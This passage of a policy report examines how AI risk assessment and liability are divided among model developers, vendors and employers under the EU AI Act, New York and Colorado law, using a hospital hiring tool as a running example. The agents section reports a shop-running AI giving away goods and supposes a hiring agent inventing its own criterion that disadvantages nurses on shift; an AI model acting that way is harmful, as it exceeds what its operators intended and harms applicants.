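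The sample was also limited: some experts nominated themselves, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The results are still fairly good evidence that AI risk specialists do not want the people harmed by these risks to be left responsible for them, but weak evidence for any particular way of dividing tests between a developer, a vendor and an employer.

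### When everyone is responsible

Teichmann concludes that responsibility should be shared, with each party addressing the risks it can control, foresee and afford to address. Sharing can make an assessment much more likely to find a fault. Suppose the developer, the vendor and the hospital group each independently have a 70 per cent chance of finding a fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

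But people may check less carefully when they know that others are checking. If each party's chance of finding the fault fell to 30 per cent, all three would miss it 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is worse than one careful assessor working alone, who would miss it 30 per cent of the time. The checks may also not be independent. If the vendor and the hospital group both rely on the developer's test, a mistake in that test affects all three checks.

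Saeri and colleagues call the result an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility but none ends up holding it. This can happen even when everyone is honest. The developer could truthfully report that it tested the model for bias, meaning in answers to general questions. The vendor might assume the test covered résumés and advertise a "bias-tested" product. The hospital group might then see no need for its own test. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that every party may believe it is complying with the rules while the complete system still discriminates.

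Some parties may also prefer not to know about problems. Reed and colleagues argue that a company that monitors closely produces evidence a regulator can later use against it, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The hospital group could decide not to count rejections by sex for this reason. Requiring parties to fix whatever problems they find would give them more reason not to look, but requiring them to look would remove the advantage of ignorance.

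Shared responsibility is safer if each task has one named owner, even when others help. For the hiring tool, the developer could be responsible for testing the model, the vendor for testing the complete product, and the hospital group for calculating selection rates each year. The "bias-tested" misunderstanding would be less likely to persist if the developer stated in its report that nobody had tested the model on résumés.

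The parties also need a rule for tasks that nobody has claimed. Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can deal with it. This works for a bias in the model but not for the lost dates, where several parties each control a part. A better default would give unclaimed tasks to whoever assembled the product, since that party chose the components and can refuse to sell the result. This would be a heavy burden for a small vendor, but the vendor could reduce it by buying only from suppliers that agree to do their share.

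### Openly released models

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems: others can remove the model's safeguards and pass on the altered version, and a developer that finds a fault can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it. For example, if 300 companies have built products on the model and only 200 install the correction, the other 100 companies' products keep the fault, and the developer may not know which they are.

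Under the principle of control, most duties would then pass to whoever downloads the model. Teichmann uses this reasoning to explain why the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models. The reasoning works fairly well for the hiring vendor, which in exchange can keep its version of the model unchanged for as long as it likes, inspect the model's internal calculations and have any evaluator test it without the developer's permission.

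Ending the developer's responsibility when it publishes a model works badly for dangerous capabilities, because the person who downloads the model may be the attacker. The developer also chose to give up control of the model. Under this rule, a company could avoid a difficult assessment by giving its model away.

Developers of open models still have duties, but these should come earlier because developers have full control only until release. Tse and colleagues argue that these developers should set more cautious thresholds in their capability tests before release, because they will have few ways to reduce the risk later. Barrett and colleagues recommend releasing such models in stages or through controlled access, while the developer can still change course.

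The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models. It is encouraging that such a developer accepts a stricter standard before release. But Tse and colleagues also explain why a very strict standard would have drawbacks, since open models let outside researchers check developers' claims and let small companies build products they could not otherwise afford. Misusing the largest models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits how many people could do it.

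### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to pursue a goal, with only limited human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Months later, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

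Newer models may well run a shop competently, but it matters more that success in one office was a poor guide to performance in another. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers cannot finish managing an agent's risks in advance, because some risks depend on the tools and permissions the agent receives and on where it works.

Suppose the vendor turns its hiring tool into an agent. The hospital group sets the goal of filling 20 nursing posts, and the agent chooses how. It writes to applicants, finds that those who reply within an hour usually accept a job, and starts to favour them. This disadvantages nurses who are on shift or looking after children. Nobody designed this rule, and testing before the sale might easily have missed it, so foreseeability is a weak basis for dividing the work.

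Control is more useful, because people can still decide what an agent may do. The vendor could prevent the agent from inventing its own criteria, and the hospital group could require a recruiter to approve each rejection. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation should restrict an agent by technical means rather than rely only on reviewing its decisions afterwards. But the hospital group can use only the restrictions the vendor has built. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that organisations formally responsible for an agent may lack the practical tools to monitor or override it.

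Agents also involve more parties. The hiring agent might use another company's background-check service, and an error there could get an applicant rejected. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of such tools often fall outside the EU AI Act's main roles, so their duties depend largely on contracts. Under the Berkeley rule, the service's provider should test its accuracy, and the agent's vendor should test what the agent does when the service returns a wrong or incomplete answer.

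Some harms may come from many agents at once. Reed and colleagues expect agents built on similar models to adopt similar strategies without any agreement between the companies that use them. If the agents of 50 hospitals all favoured applicants who replied quickly, a nurse who replied slowly because of night shifts could be rejected by all 50. A vendor might notice this if it supplied every hospital, but not if the hospitals had bought from several vendors. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already collect under the Act. That body would also need information about ordinary rejections, since no hospital would have reason to report the nurse's case as an incident.

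## How the law assigns duties and liability along the supply chain

A law or a contract must turn principles such as control and foreseeability into duties before anyone is obliged to test a hiring tool. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the developer, the vendor and the hospital group, but leaves most of the assessment to the vendor. New York City made the employer responsible for assessment. If an assessment fails, or nobody carries one out, liability law determines who pays for any resulting harm.

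### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and give information to companies that build systems on the model. This information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Article 55 adds testing duties for the most capable models.

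The annex does not mention test results. A developer could therefore supply every item on the list without telling the vendor how often the model misreads a résumé with missing dates. The vendor could argue that it needs error rates to understand the model's limitations, but the Act does not specify how detailed that understanding has to be.

The vendor has much heavier duties, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) goes through the seven main requirements using the example of a screening tool built on another company's model. The vendor needs a risk management system, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records of the tool's operation, clear information for employers, a way for people to oversee the tool, and adequate accuracy and security.

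Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn these requirements into questions for vendors. They conclude that a vendor may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, both before and after it starts selling the tool. The employer may then struggle to oversee a product that its supplier does not fully understand. The researchers analysed one imagined system and have yet to test their questions on real products.

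Before selling the tool, the vendor must check that it meets the requirements, but doesn't have to involve an outsider. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of sensitive uses for which the Act requires outside assessment bodies to be designated. The EU has thus given the main assessment of hiring tools to the vendor, which knows the product well but also profits from selling it.

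The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the hospital group's duties, which are mostly about using the tool properly. The group must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

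Article 26 does not expressly require the group to test for bias, and a group that never counts rejections by sex may never find a reason to suspend the tool. But deployers must monitor a system according to its instructions. If the vendor instructs customers to calculate selection rates every year, that calculation becomes part of the hospital group's legal duty. A cautious vendor could include such an instruction to get evidence it cannot collect itself, although customers might prefer a competitor with shorter instructions.

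The Digital Omnibus also removed one legal obstacle to such tests. In a new Article 4a, the European Parliament and Council allowed employers to process sensitive data, such as applicants' disabilities or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not require employers to run the tests. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also may not let other parties see it, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor.

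### Which employers must assess fundamental rights

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, this duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain other systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare as an example of a public service, and banks and insurers as examples of the other deployers.

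The hospital group would therefore apparently have to carry out an assessment even if it is a private company. A supermarket chain that used the same tool to hire cashiers would not, although the tool might harm rejected applicants in the same way. The distinction makes sense for systems that decide who gets a public service, but it makes less sense for recruitment.

In the assessment, the hospital group has to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the tool and what the group will do if harm occurs. The AI Office has to write a questionnaire for this, and deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The wording of the questionnaire may matter a good deal, because students in Johnson and Heidari's classroom test tended to notice the harms covered by the questions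 on their form. If the questionnaire has no question about career breaks, the hospital group could leave them out of its assessment.

### The postponed dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 25 to 27.

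| Party | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | August 2025 |
| Vendor | Assess the hiring tool and show that it meets the requirements | December 2027 |
| Hospital group | Oversee and monitor the tool; assess its effects on fundamental rights | December 2027 |

The EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

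If a vendor puts a tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. According to the official text, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sold a single copy on 1 December 2027 could therefore keep selling the same tool without ever doing the assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, so the exemption would last longest for private employers.

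This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a new one would be safer. It may matter less for tools built on general-purpose models, because their developers replace models often. The official text leaves open whether a new underlying model is a significant change in the tool's design.

### How a party takes on another's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer becomes a provider, with all the vendor's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the hospital group renamed the hiring tool "NurseMatch" and offered it to other hospitals, the group would be the provider, unless its contract with the vendor allocated the duties differently.

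*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of substantial modification. A retailer buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this would probably make the retailer the provider, because the vendor never assessed the tool for such uses or data.

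Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off with the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Any of these could change who gets rejected, but the classification depends on whether the vendor foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment. If the hiring vendor tested cut-offs from 50 to 70, the hospital group could safely choose 60, but a cut-off of 85 would be outside the vendor's assessment.

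Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose between a broad assessment, which costs them more but lets customers change the settings freely, and a narrow one, which costs less but leaves customers to reassess the tool whenever they go beyond what it covers. The hospital group would be wise to ask which kind it is getting before it signs, since it is less able to test the tool than the vendor is.

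The purpose of a general assistant is even harder to pin down. Suppose recruiters rank nurses themselves but ask the assistant to summarise résumés or compare the candidates. Schnurr considers it unclear whether their employer has changed the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the paper's series, and may well prefer a high threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because a hospital group cannot do a proper conformity assessment of an office assistant when it knows almost nothing about the underlying model. But a summary that omits a nurse's specialist training can keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score can.

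An AI agent's purpose may change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, an agent with access to a company's personnel files might start comparing applicants as one step in a larger task. Article 25 depends on finding someone who modified the system or its purpose, so Schnurr suggests that the Commission provide guidance on such cases.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

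The vendor is the provider of the hiring tool. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the vendor also becomes the provider of the model inside the tool only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the vendor does become the model's provider, it owes the documentation that Article 53 requires.

The Commission's guidelines give a rough numerical test for such a change. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission expects a change to be significant if the modifier uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The modifier must then document the change. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the testing duties in Article 55.

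A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

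The vendor trains the model further on 100,000 old applications of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Training on these 300 million tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.26 × 10^20 operations, about 1/17,000 of the threshold. The vendor would need five billion applications to reach the threshold in a single pass.

Almost no business that adapts a model for its own product will come near the threshold. This spares small companies paperwork that the developer is better able to do. But the test measures the amount of further training, and even a small amount can have a large effect, such as the weakened safeguards that Williams and colleagues describe.

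Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes combining the computation threshold with a structured search for new or increased risks, called consequence scanning. A modifier that used little computation but made the model more dangerous would then count as its provider. This would catch the modifications that matter most for safety, but it would be harder to apply than the threshold alone, because a modifier can calculate its computation in a minute but might have to test the model extensively to find out whether a risk had increased.

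A series of small changes may also escape the test. Suppose a company modifies a model four times, each time using 10 per cent of the original computation. Each change is below the one-third threshold, but together they come to 40 per cent. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not settle whether to add such changes together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they have to count them all.

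When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who has to update the model's documentation. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original developer, even though the developer did not make the change and the Act does not oblige the modifier to report it. This matters less for the hiring tool, whose vendor has to assess the complete product anyway, than for a product outside the high-risk list, such as a chatbot for students. The chatbot's maker could alter the model's behaviour considerably without anyone having to document the change.

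Small changes can also add up across separate products. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The second uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps to allocate beds. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the vendor had already assessed, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives risk scores that mean something slightly different, and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Only the hospital can test the four systems together.

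### What information a vendor can demand

The Act gives the vendor some help getting information from its suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Since the Digital Omnibus, authorities can fine companies that breach this duty.

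The vendor still has to negotiate the details. A developer with thousands of customers will probably offer the same terms to all of them, and a small vendor may have to accept them or choose another model. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which small vendors could cite in negotiations, but nobody has to use them.

The rule also applies unevenly to free software. A company that gives away a résumé parser under an open-source licence does not have to make an agreement with the vendor, even though the parser may be what loses the dates. Developers of open general-purpose models are not exempt, but if the vendor downloads such a model, it is hard to see what the two companies would agree on beyond the licence.

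If the vendor instead converts a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a hiring tool, the original provider must hand over documentation, reveal known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban is reasonable if the provider enforces it. If the provider bans recruitment in its terms but keeps selling to recruitment companies, the ban doesn't protect applicants, and they also lose the benefit of a well-informed assessment.

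### New York City's audit law

New York City's audit law, which has applied since July 2023, covers automated tools that make or substantially assist hiring decisions. Employers must obtain a yearly audit, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined how employers responded. With 155 student investigators, they searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents an applicant should be able to find. Eighteen employers (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3 per cent) had posted a notice.

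The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a ranking alongside the applications can conclude that it is exempt. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because it depends on how the recruiters work.

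The hospital group could make the same argument for most of its process, because its recruiters read the applications above the cut-off and make up their own minds. Below the cut-off, the outcome depends on the score alone, and those applicants most need an audit. A clearer law would require every employer that uses a screening tool to publish a statement, and those that consider themselves exempt would have to explain why. Wright and colleagues could then have distinguished employers without a tool from those that had ignored the law.

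The audits also compare selection rates only by sex, race and ethnicity, not disability. The New York evidence shows that a duty on deployers can fail if they decide for themselves whether it applies. It is weaker evidence about how well deployers would do under a broader, actively enforced law.

### Colorado's division of duties

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally enacted, divided duties between developers and deployers. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. Wang and colleagues group the law with others designed for AI that makes or supports decisions about people in many fields, such as hiring and lending.

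The law required a developer to tell deployers about a system's foreseeable uses, known limitations, training data and test results, and to supply what they needed for an impact assessment. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system every year and after any substantial modification, and explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected. Small employers were exempt from some of these duties if they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data.

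Colorado's definition of "developer" includes anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system, so the hiring vendor would probably be one. The hospital group would have to assess the tool each year, whereas under the EU Act the vendor does the main assessment before selling the tool. Colorado's approach would produce evidence about real applicants, and the developer's duty to disclose test results would help where Article 53 might not. But every employer above the size limit would have to repeat much of the work.

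Legislators reopened the law in 2025 and postponed it before any of these duties took effect. The original text shows one way to divide the work, but there is no evidence of how well employers would have carried it out.

### Who pays after harm

All these rules set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, whereas liability law applies afterwards. A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused the loss.

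Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer generally should not be liable for harm that arises only from how someone else applies its model. They make an exception if the developer failed to give adequate instructions or to warn about limitations it knew of. In the hiring case, a developer that knew its model treated undated periods as time without work, and did not tell the vendor, would have a weak defence. A developer that had never tested for this would have a better one, unless a court decided that a careful developer would have tested.

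American courts apply a more specific rule, the component-parts doctrine, to products made of parts. The maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Otherwise the company that designed the finished product is responsible. For example, a firm that sells a sound electric motor does not have to foresee that a customer will put it in a badly designed saw.

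The rule works because a motor has a specification, and a motor that overheats at its rated load is defective. A general-purpose model has no specification for comparing nurses, so a court would first have to decide what the model should have been able to do. Unlike the motor firm, the developer may also stay involved by running the model on its own computers, updating it, filtering its answers and selling a service for training it further. A court could treat some of this as taking part in the design of the hiring tool.

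The doctrine is even harder to apply when a vendor modifies the model. A saw maker installs the motor unchanged, but a vendor that trains a model further changes the model's parameters. The result combines the developer's work and the vendor's, and nobody can separate the two to find which one caused a failure.

Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same requests as the modified version. If the original behaves well under standard test conditions, they consider it reasonable to blame the modification or the customer's use of the model. This method is practical and gives developers a reason to keep old versions, but it could mislead a court because standard tests may not include the situation that reveals a fault.

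Even a good comparison may not help an individual. Suppose the original model wrongly marks down 2 per cent of nurses with career breaks and the modified one marks down 6 per cent. If the modification added errors without removing any, the chance that it caused a particular rejection is 4 in 6, or 67 per cent. A nurse who has to show that the vendor more likely than not caused her loss could win. But if the original model's rate was 3 per cent, the chance is exactly half for each company, and she could lose against both although one of them caused her loss.

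### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these difficulties. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that appears likely. The court can also order a company to disclose evidence.

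The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The component's maker has a defence, similar to the American doctrine, if the defect came from the design of the finished product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer.

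Hacker and Holweg want this last rule to match the AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a model's provider by modifying it also becomes its manufacturer. A single test would be easier for companies to follow. It would work better if it checked for new risks, as Hacker and Holweg propose, than if it used only the Commission's computation threshold.

One of their examples shows where the Directive could help. A company adapts a language model to answer factory maintenance questions by looking up documents, but the documents are out of date and the answers put workers in danger. An injured worker could claim against the company that supplied the system without having to work out who was careless.

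A nurse whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects would get no such help, because the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough. Her best claim would usually be a discrimination claim against the employer, which knows least about how the tool works. In the United States, applicants have had some success in suing companies further up the supply chain. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed the case to continue in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether its software discriminated.

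### Whether liability can replace assessment

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, regulators might not need to tell them what to assess. A vendor facing €1 million in claims would spend €50,000 on a test that prevented them. Liability would also cover uses that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, which is an advantage for general-purpose models.

The argument depends on victims being able to claim compensation. Suppose a fault in the hiring tool causes 1,000 wrongful rejections, each costing the applicant €1,000. If only one applicant in 100 finds out, sues and wins, the vendor pays €10,000. The test would save applicants €1 million but cost the vendor five times the €10,000 it would save in damages. Most wrongfully rejected applicants do not know that they were better qualified than the people interviewed, so one in 100 may well be too high.

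Liability fails for a different reason in catastrophes, where the damage can exceed what the developer is able to pay. If a model helped to cause €10 billion of damage and its developer had assets of €500 million, the victims could recover at most 5 per cent, and the developer would have no more to lose if the damage were ten times greater. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would have to estimate the risk before setting a price, so somebody would still need to assess the model.

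Liability is most useful for harms between these extremes, where the victim notices an injury, can connect it to a product and can sue a company able to pay, as in the factory worker's case. Even then, liability and assessment work better together. A court can use an assessment to judge a company's conduct, and the threat of liability gives the company a reason to do more than fill in the form. That threat can also make lawyers reluctant to let anyone write down a known fault, as Selbst warned about impact assessments. A rule that treated a missing assessment as evidence against a company would reduce the advantage of keeping no records.

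### What contracts can shift

Companies use contracts to fill the gaps in these laws, and the terms tend to favour whoever writes them. Orrick advises developers to require customers to report modifications promptly, provide documentation, allow audits and observe limits on what they may change. It also suggests that customers reimburse the developer for updating its paperwork and for any fine caused by the customer's breach.

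Some of these terms would improve an assessment, because the developer would learn how vendors change its model, which the Act does not otherwise ensure. But the list comes from advice on protecting the developer, and the vendor also needs information from the developer. It would want error rates for relevant tasks, permission to test the model and publish the results, notice before the developer replaces the model, and the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. The hospital group would want similar promises from the vendor, including access to the parser's records for rejected applications.

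Developers of open models have less freedom to impose terms, because to benefit from the Act's exemptions they must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. Orrick notes that the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights but has not defined which terms qualify.

A contract usually changes who bears the cost of a breach but leaves the legal duty with the same company. The hospital group can make the vendor promise to pay any compensation for discrimination, but a rejected nurse can still sue the hospital group. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A promise to pay is also limited by what the company making it can afford. If a developer were fined €15 million because of a vendor's breach and the vendor had €2 million,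 the developer would bear most of the fine whatever the contract stated.

Such promises can also weaken the incentive to assess risks. A hospital group that expects the vendor to cover every claim has less reason to check its own cut-off, and a vendor that has accepted unlimited liability may spend less on tests to offset the expense. The group could instead make payment depend on evidence, for example by withholding a tenth of the yearly fee until the vendor delivers test results for résumés with career breaks.
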